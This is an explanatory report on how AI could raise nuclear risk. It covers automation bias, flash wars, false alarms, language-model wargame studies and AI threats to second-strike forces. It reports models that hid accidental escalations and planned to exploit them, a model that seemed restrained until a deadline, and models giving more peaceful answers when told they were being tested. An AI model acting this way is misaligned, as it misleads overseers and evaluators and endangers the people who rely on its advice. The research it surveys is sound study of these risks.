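The largest experiment on a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants saw advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI system and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn counted these changes to separate trust in the adviser from skill at the task.

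People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. People's willingness to switch their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The over-reliance is a concern for the Pentagon because many users of GenAI.mil have probably moved from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers may do better, or they may do worse when tired and under fire.

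In newer experiments on what they call "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and access to a chatbot, which they had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly (Defense One, 2026). In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no chatbot, and a wrong one lowered it by 15. Time pressure did not remove the effect.

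On those figures, a chatbot improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than three times in eight (25 × 3 = 15 × 5). An intelligence agency that counts correct answers would therefore favour a tool that is right 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, however, the tool could lead analysts into mistakes they would have caught working alone. Average accuracy is the wrong measure if one of those mistakes concerns a nuclear-armed state.

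Defense One also covers a Princeton experiment by Batista and Griffiths on whether chatbots reinforce what users already believe. They asked 557 people to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. Participants given random examples that fitted the rule found it five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot, which also left people overconfident. If an analyst already suspects a ship, a chatbot may likewise reinforce that suspicion even if it is wrong.

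### Flash wars

Some analysts worry that automated defences could start a war before any officer understands what is happening. If two countries deploy them, a drone on one side could react to a drone on the other, and each reaction could set off the next. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, developed this idea of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018).

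The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A trading firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace that depended on how much others were trading, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of this in the next twenty. Futures prices stopped falling when the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

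Two automated rules that are harmless separately can escalate when each responds to the other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059), and ten rounds made them almost eleven times as high.

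Military systems could form the same kind of loop. If each side answers a move with one that is 10% stronger, every round of two responses multiplies the violence by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If each answers with one that is 10% weaker, the factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the clash dies out. Neither side can work out the factor alone, because it depends on the other's secret settings.

The comparison with markets has weaknesses. Trading programs can buy and sell without human approval, whereas armed forces seldom let machines fire without it except in last-ditch defence against missiles. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position, and they run out of ammunition. States that have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would also have to break that pledge before a machine could launch them on its own. A flash skirmish between drones, air defences or hacking tools is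 more plausible than a flash nuclear war.

Such a skirmish could still leave leaders with a dangerously rushed decision. They would learn that ships had been sunk without knowing whether the enemy had ordered the attack, and nobody could pause the fighting the way a stock exchange can pause trading. Telephone lines between governments help only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US fighters shot down a Chinese balloon.

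Nobody has observed a flash war, so the evidence consists of analogies and games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame at the research organisation RAND in which experts played out a future crisis in Asia, and the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players were people imagining how machines would act, so the result is more a reason to test such systems together than a forecast.

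### False alarms before AI

Machines and people produced false warnings of attack long before anyone used AI. On 9 November 1979, American command centres saw signs of a massive Soviet missile attack on their screens. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

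On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistakenly believed that a fighter was diving towards them. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved the airliner.

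AI might prevent other errors of this kind. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison of targets with public services such as Google Maps, which could have raised doubts about the school in Minab. Since that strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and according to Zee News it has already found some. Such tools help only if they are accurate enough, and older ones often were not. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer models may do much better.

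In both 1979 and 1983, people could check the alarm against radar data that the faulty system had not touched, or against a theory of how a real attack would begin. AI can provide this kind of independent check if it reviews a conclusion that somebody else has reached, but it can also remove the check. The chatbot in the ship case merged public sources and secret intercepts into one answer, so an officer who saw only the finished report could not tell whether the sources agreed. Whether AI makes false alarms more or less dangerous therefore depends partly on at what stage an armed force uses it.

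The long record without a nuclear war is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. If one of these alarms had led to a full-scale nuclear war, few people might be left to study it. Historians also know only about the incidents that governments have disclosed. The ship case has the same limitation, and shows only that people can catch a chatbot's mistake.

### A calculation with invented numbers

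An invented example shows how much an increase in errors might matter. Suppose rival nuclear powers receive 20 serious false reports about one another a year. Reviewers miss one in 20, and half of those they miss lead to the use of force. One use of force in 20 becomes a fight between major powers, and one such fight in 20 turns nuclear. Now suppose AI doubles both the number of false reports and the share that reviewers miss.

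| Step | Share that reaches this step | Expected events a year | Expected events a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false reports | – | 20 | 40 |
| Reports that pass review | 0.05 (0.10 with AI) | 1 | 4 |
| Uses of force | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Major-power fights | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear wars | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |

The yearly chance of nuclear war rises from 0.125% to 0.5%, which over ten years is an increase from about 1.2% to 4.9%. The risk quadruples because two quantities each double. One of these is the share of false reports that reviewers miss, which rises from 5% to 10%. That change would be hard to notice, because many organisations would still consider catching 90% of false reports a good result.

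But by the same arithmetic, AI could leave the risk unchanged or even lower it. If it doubles the number of false reports while better checking halves the share that passes review, the risk stays at 0.125%. If AI only improves the checking, the risk falls.

There is no public count of serious false reports, with or without AI. The ship case and the anonymous remark that it was not isolated show only that the number is above zero. There is better evidence on the share of false reports that get past review. Experiments consistently find that people miss more errors when they trust the machine that made them, but none measured a chain of experienced officers reviewing one another's work. The whole chain failed at Minab, and in the ship case it stopped the false report only at the last moment.

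There are also cases of a false report leading to force, but too few to estimate a rate. The example assumes that, with AI, false reports lead to two uses of force a year, which would be hard to hide when the victim is another nuclear power. If AI were already having this effect, the public would probably know of more cases than one cancelled boarding.

History is more reassuring about what follows a mistaken use of force. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency, but the databases that should have prevented the mistake still listed the embassy's old address. The target database was later out of date in a similar way for the school in Minab. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the United States apologised and paid compensation, and the two armed forces never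 fought. One case in twenty may therefore be too high an estimate for peacetime. It could be far too low during a war over Taiwan, when each side would expect an attack and mistake an accident for the start of it. The steps are also not independent, because such a crisis would bring more false reports, less time to review them and a greater readiness to shoot.

The last step, from direct conflict to nuclear war, has the least evidence. Nuclear powers have fought each other directly on a significant scale only a few times, notably the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999, and neither conflict turned nuclear. We would expect that if the chance of escalation were 5% each time, but even at 30%, both conflicts would stay non-nuclear about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Uncertainty about this one number can therefore make the estimate for the whole chain wrong by a factor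 of six. A nuclear war would also not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

The case for independent review depends much less on these uncertain figures. Another check that catches half of the remaining false reports would halve the risk, whatever the true figures for the later steps. It would also take time, and in his strategy Hegseth treats delay as the greater danger.

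## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

A language model could help to cause a war through its advice, even if every fact it reports is correct. For example, it might recommend a nuclear threat when officers ask how to respond to a rival's mobilisation. Officers can't check that advice the way they can check a claim about a ship's cargo, by opening the hold. Researchers have therefore placed models in simulated crises and recorded the models' choices.

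Two studies seem to contradict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted three models against one another, and by his count at least one side crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 95% of the games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments, and each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole gap.

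In an earlier study in 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel and their co-authors let models run invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the models wrote up to 250 words of reasoning and chose among 27 actions, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

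### A tournament between three models

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads. State Beta has a much larger army and a leader whom the briefing describes as unpredictable and ambitious. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

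In every turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces a move and secretly chooses its actual one, which may be different. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that runs from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranks the options by number but shows the models only the descriptions.

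Under the game's scoring, the side that picks the more violent option generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a big enough lead wins outright. Fighting wears down armies and arsenals, but civilian deaths do not affect the score.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. Each share is out of 14, because a game between a model and its own copy counts twice.

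| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical threshold | Strategic threat | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling covers alerts, deployments and threats. Tactical weapons are meant for military targets near the fighting, while full strategic war means attacking population centres. Most games involved nuclear weapons, but full strategic war was rare, with 7% representing one game and 14% representing two.

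The models also rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose, in about 7% of moves, was to return to pre-crisis positions. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

### What the 95% refers to

Press accounts used the 95% figure for different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for threats of nuclear strikes. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gave it as the share of games in which at least one side signalled. In Payne's results, at least one side signalled in every game, and both did in 95%. Separately, at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games (20 out of 21). In the remaining game,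 GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quoted Payne as saying that nuclear use was "near-universal", which fits his count of games that crossed the tactical threshold.

The 95% is the share of games in which either side chose at least one action at or above the tactical threshold. A game contained about 31 moves on average, counting both sides. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on an online forum, points out that no model chose such actions in more than about 11% of its moves.

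Even "use" is slightly too strong a word, because Payne counts every rung from a tactical strike upwards as tactical use, and two of the higher rungs are only threats against cities. Claude described one of them as "staying below actual nuclear use". A game with such a threat but no nuclear strike would still count. Payne notes that strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times, so the number of games with a nuclear explosion may be somewhat below 20.

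### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. The deadline made little difference to how violently Claude and Gemini played on average, but it made a large difference to GPT-5.2's play. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote in its reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

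GPT-5.2's late escalation was more dangerous because it had shown restraint earlier in the game. Twice, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, citing GPT-5.2's record of not acting on its threats, just before GPT-5.2 struck. GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious and passed a safety test that had no deadline.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. In two of those, the state's survival is at stake, and in one of the two the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". But GPT-5.2 also crossed the threshold in the mineral contest and in a territorial standoff, and neither briefing contains a warning that the losing state would perish. The warnings about survival therefore cannot explain the whole change.

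Accidents complicate the results further. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and caused both of GPT-5.2's full strategic wars. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one rung below the top, and in the other a series of tactical strikes, three rungs below. Payne writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but he repeatedly states the opposite in the main text. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose briefing made "decisive nuclear action" a condition of success.

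The forum post objects that Payne's totals include accidents, which only ever escalated the crisis. This is a fair criticism of the 14% for GPT-5.2, whose deliberate rate was zero. It may also affect the figures for tactical use, because a three-rung accident turns the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike, and Payne's table does not separate such strikes from deliberate ones. However, accidents do not explain the several tactical strikes that GPT-5.2 had already ordered before the program turned them into a strategic war.

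How the models handled accidents is relevant to inadvertent escalation. When a model's action went further than it had intended, the program notified the model and prompted it to consider saying so. No model told its opponent that an escalation was a mistake, and some planned to exploit the confusion. The opponents saw only the action and treated it as deliberate. Accidents occurred in most of the games, so this pattern does not rest on a few cases.

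### A benchmark of written scenarios

Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at the AI company Scale AI. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by placing different real countries in the deciding role and adding sentences to the text. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

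In one escalation scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model advises the United States by choosing no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It answers once, and nobody responds to its choice. The researchers shuffled the options for every run because models tend to pick options in certain positions more often.

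The models very rarely recommended nuclear use in the escalation scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, GPT-5.2 did in fewer than one answer in 10,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate, did in 1.9%. Threats were much more common. The combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged over all eight models, this combined rate was about 10% when they advised the United States and 31% when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since nuclear states have different doctrines and some do threaten early use.

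The models' answers also varied between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, it recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and no escalation at all in another.

Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did. When asked whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time.

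The benchmark also measures how existential language affects a model's advice. The researchers compared the plain escalation scenarios with versions that added two sentences. In the scenario about the American arsenal, the first said that strategists see a possible "existential threat to national interests", and the second that some people advocate a high-yield nuclear strike. Together, such sentences significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use in three of the eight models: from 15.8% to 24.0% for DeepSeek, from 12.8% to 17.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 20.9% to 25.0% for GLM. In the other five, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

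The researchers never tested the survival sentence alone, so it is unknown how much of this effect it caused. A second version kept the survival sentence but mentioned a tactical strike instead of a strategic one. It had a significant effect only on DeepSeek, whose rate rose by 5.4 points. This suggests that mentioning a strategic strike contributed to the original effect, at least for DeepSeek. In a real crisis, survival language and talk of strategic strikes would often occur together, since people who call a threat existential tend to want drastic options considered. But the benchmark doesn't prove that the word "existential" by itself makes a model more warlike.

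### Why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently

The studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers and Payne counts whole games. A low rate of nuclear strikes per answer can become a high rate per game if the game is long. If each move independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game of 31 moves would be 1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>, or 47%.

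For GPT-5.2, though, counting by game instead of by move explains almost none of the difference between the benchmark and Payne's games. It made about 16 moves in an average game of Payne's. At its benchmark rate of less than one in 10,000 moves, it would have used a nuclear weapon in fewer than one game in 600, but it crossed Payne's threshold in 64% of its games.

The most important reason is probably that Payne's game rewards escalation. A model that holds back while its opponent escalates loses territory and eventually the game. The benchmark has no scoring, so a model isn't penalized for advising restraint. Pressure also builds over the course of Payne's games, because each model remembers its opponent's threats and broken promises and may have to respond to an opponent that has just used a nuclear weapon. In the benchmark, a model only reads a paragraph describing a crisis. Payne's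 escalation ladder also has more nuclear steps, including limited strikes that a model can describe as controlled, while the benchmark's only nuclear choices are a threat and nuclear use. Finally, the models in Payne's games played leaders with ambitions and reputations, while those in the benchmark were advisers.

None of these explanations has been tested separately, but another experiment shows how much the rules can raise the launch rate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented the decision as the last move of a board game. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, a launch wins immediately, without retaliation, and the model is told that the leadership expects to win. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was already far ahead.

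| Study | GPT-5.2's task | What nuclear use brings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state once | No score | Nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Territory | Tactical threshold crossed in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Territory, and a way out of certain defeat | Tactical threshold crossed in 100% of games |
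| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a board game | Certain victory | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

GPT-5.2 can make almost no nuclear recommendations or a great many, depending on the rules and the goal it is given, so no single row shows what the model is really like. A developer who reported only the first row, or a critic who reported only the last, would be accurate but would leave out this variation.

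### From simulations to real advice

Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, argue that we can learn about models from games between them, but not about how people would behave in a crisis. They do not find the escalation surprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy that models learn from are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts private.

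This is a strong objection to predicting a war over Taiwan by having two chatbots simulate it. It is much weaker against the worry about advice, because there the model's own behavior is what matters. If models have learned from one-sided books, officers who consult them will get one-sided advice.

Still, these experiments differ greatly from conditions in a real headquarters. In Payne's games, no commander could reject a model's choice, and no staff, ally or diplomat argued against it. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of those decisions. A model that helped people make such a decision would also work with secret documents and instructions that none of these experiments reproduced.

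Neither study compared the models with human players, so we can't say that the models are more warlike than people would be under the same rules. Experienced officers who knew that only territory counted might also have fired tactical weapons on the last turn.

The models in these studies are also ageing, but newer models are still sensitive to a single sentence. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, whether to start a war in scenarios that did not mention nuclear weapons. Their average willingness was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell by 13.4 points, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The result also casts doubt on reassuring test scores, since a model may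 give more peaceful answers when the prompt says it is being tested. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

The most useful experiment would give real officers advice from a model and compare their decisions with those of officers without it. Jensen and colleagues leave studies of people and models working together to future research. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes an exercise in which people played through a crisis in the Arctic against a model that made Russia's decisions. The model kept up effective pressure on them, but it tended to behave like a highly rational state and could give too little weight to a leader's psychology and political volatility. An adviser with this tendency might fail to warn of a reckless opponent. But the players did not receive advice from a model, so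 the exercise cannot show whether they would have followed it.

For these reasons, we cannot estimate how likely a nuclear war is from the experiments. That would require knowing how often leaders or their staff consult a model in a crisis, how often its advice changes what they do, and how the other side responds, none of which Payne's 95% figure measures.

The experiments do give good evidence that advice from these models is unstable, since it can change with the wording, the deadline, the country and even the language. In Touchent's board game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its thinking in English raised the 40% rate to 93%, although the crisis was the same.

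Such instability is dangerous because a user normally sees only one answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs. On average, four out of five officers who ask once won't find out that it sometimes recommends one. An officer who favors a threat can keep asking, and has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). If he shows his superiors only that answer, it will look like independent support for his view, and automation bias may lead them to trust it too readily.

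Staff could guard against this by asking every question several times in different wording and reporting all the answers. This would expose inconsistent advice, but advice can be consistent and still be bad. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

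## Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

AI could make nuclear war more likely by working well, not only by giving false information or bad advice. If a country's AI could reliably find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons, that country might hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack, and the rival would have reason to fear one.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It discourages a first strike because an attacker who destroys most of the enemy's weapons can still lose its own cities to the rest. Leaders who are sure their weapons would survive also have time to check whether an alarm is real. If they expected to lose the weapons within minutes, they would have to decide whether to launch based on the alarm alone.

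Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the United States had lost much of its early nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union by the early 1960s. American policy then moved towards mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither side should start a nuclear war because neither could win it. Later treaties restricted weapons that upset this balance, including missile defences.

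Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by locating warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could quickly disable command systems. For a first strike to be safe for the attacker, AI-aided sensors would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once, and missile defences would have to stop whatever survived. The threatened state might respond by automating its retaliation or launching early, even if these conditions were not met and its weapons were safe.

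### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly rely on sound to find them. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that nuclear submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater.

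AI might help find submarines by picking out patterns in noise that older software misses. A 2025 Chinese defence study suggested that AI could leave a submarine only a 5% chance of survival (Chen, *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*). DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that this is a bluff, since boasting about technology is an old form of psychological warfare. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, still expects AI to make the ocean transparent.

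*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) tests that prediction most directly, by reviewing the technologies themselves. It concludes that only the use of AI on passive sonar data can improve detection, and only gradually. According to an MIT summary of Sanchez's research, quantum sensors would not solve the problems that now limit detection, and finding submarines from space would require implausible advances. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. However, his assessment of the AI methods relies on unclassified research, and a navy that had made a breakthrough would have strong reasons to hide it.

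A high detection rate is also of little use without a low rate of false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 30 million square kilometres of ocean, which a navy divides into 300,000 squares. Its system detects 95% of the submarines and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand empty squares. It will report about 310 contacts, of which only nine or ten are submarines.

American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and leave port near the territory of US allies, so both countries keep them in protected waters close to home. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the countries protecting these submarines more than those hunting them, because a navy can install and maintain equipment more easily near its own coast. The United States also had 50 attack submarines to hunt them with in 2022, down from 96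 in 1985.

He also discusses a danger that could arise without a disarming strike. In a conventional war, American forces hunting China's attack submarines could accidentally threaten its missile submarines. Chinese leaders might then think the United States was trying to remove their ability to retaliate.

### Why finding nine out of ten is not enough

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 0.9 probability of tracking each one at the moment of attack. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of tracking all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. Raising the probability for each submarine to 0.99 raises the chance of tracking all ten to 90%. But the attacker must also destroy them, and if each attack on a tracked submarine succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of destroying all ten is 54%.

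A single missed submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Although sinking nine of ten enemy ships would be a major victory in most battles, an attacker that did so in a nuclear first strike could still lose its capital and most of its large cities.

The number of submarines at sea also matters. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and it usually has only one on patrol. An attacker with a 90% chance of tracking each submarine would have the same chance of tracking Britain's entire force at sea. Better sensors would therefore threaten small arsenals long before they threatened the American one.

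The attacker's chance of tracking all ten submarines may be higher or lower than 35%, because that figure assumes each detection is independent. Suppose all ten have the same noisy pump, and the attacker's sensors pick up the noise from all of them 90% of the time and from none of them otherwise. The attacker then tracks all ten 90% of the time. Suppose instead that the attacker has only nine vessels to trail them and always follows nine of the ten. It still tracks each submarine 90% of the time on average, but it never tracks all ten. A leader who hears that the navy can track nine submarines in ten has therefore learned very little about whether a first strike would work.

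### Mobile launchers and missile defence

Missile launchers on trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they can move after an attacker spots them. If a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker must either watch the truck continuously and correct the missile's aim in flight, or strike from much closer. AI can search satellite images far faster than analysts, so it probably threatens launchers on land more than submarines. The launchers' owner can still hide them using tunnels, bad weather and dummy trucks.

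After a first strike, missile defences would have to stop the retaliation. They would face fewer warheads than in a full attack, so even defences too weak to stop a full attack can frighten a rival who also fears a first strike. But even near-perfect defences are not good enough. If one surviving submarine fires 80 warheads and the defences have an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 80 is about 45%.

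Experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, despite growing American defences, according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026). Russia is developing new weapons anyway. The Burevestnik might be able to reach its target by a roundabout route that avoids radar, which would hedge against better defences in the future.

### Fearon's countermeasures

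James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that a well-prepared nuclear power's countermeasures would defeat an attempt to disarm it, even if the attacker had artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. His argument appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

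A state could multiply decoys, disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, or choose among plans by flipping coins, which no AI could predict. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal, where foreign navies could not reach them. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

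Fearon's best argument is that nobody can rehearse the destruction of an entire arsenal. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, and the attacker would have no real data to check an AI's estimate of success against. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any computer. This argument is weaker, because better algorithms might make the calculation easier, though they could not recover a signal that never reached a sensor.

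But Fearon's remedies take time, and AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed before the other side has adapted. Some of the remedies are also dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could be stolen or explode by accident, and missiles that accept no messages after launch cannot be called back. Fearon acknowledges that trying to restore deterrence could bring new risks as well as costs. His case is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will make nuclear retaliation impossible than against the claim that AI will make the world more dangerous.

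### Fear of a first strike

Leaders may not believe a disarming strike would fail. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same RAND collection, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

A frightened state has many options short of war, such as building more weapons, sending more submarines to sea or scattering its mobile launchers. Some of these steps could look like preparations for an attack. For instance, if Russia launched its Burevestnik cruise missile early to keep it from being destroyed on the ground, other states might see the launch as a warning to back off or as the start of a war.

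The most dangerous response is a policy of launching as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. It protects the weapons from a surprise attack but leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm. If a state adopted this policy because it feared AI could find its submarines, AI would have raised the chance that a false alarm leads to war, even if it never found any.

Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would consider the possible gains worth the risk. He worries more about reciprocal fear, in which each side considers striking because it expects the other to strike. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence is only partly reassuring, since a leader who deliberately launches because of a false belief has not started a war by accident in the usual sense.

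Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks AGI could make such crises less likely. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that most crises escalate because states misread one another. An advanced system could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or warn leaders that a threat was likely to backfire. If both sides' systems predicted similar consequences, their governments would have a common basis for diplomacy. She considers the years before AGI the most dangerous, because states will be unsure how far their rivals have progressed. She would therefore prefer development to be fast and visible.

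Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that China, among others, might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter in the same collection, objects to speed itself because competition tempts developers to neglect safety.

Kreps's argument works better for misunderstandings about intentions than for fears that submarines can be found. A government can publish its AI's test results without revealing whether its navy can find a rival's submarines. To reassure the rival that it can't, the government would have to reveal its best sensors, and even then it could not prove that it had no better ones. Two AI systems might also disagree, since today's language models give unstable advice in simulated crises.

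### Automated retaliation

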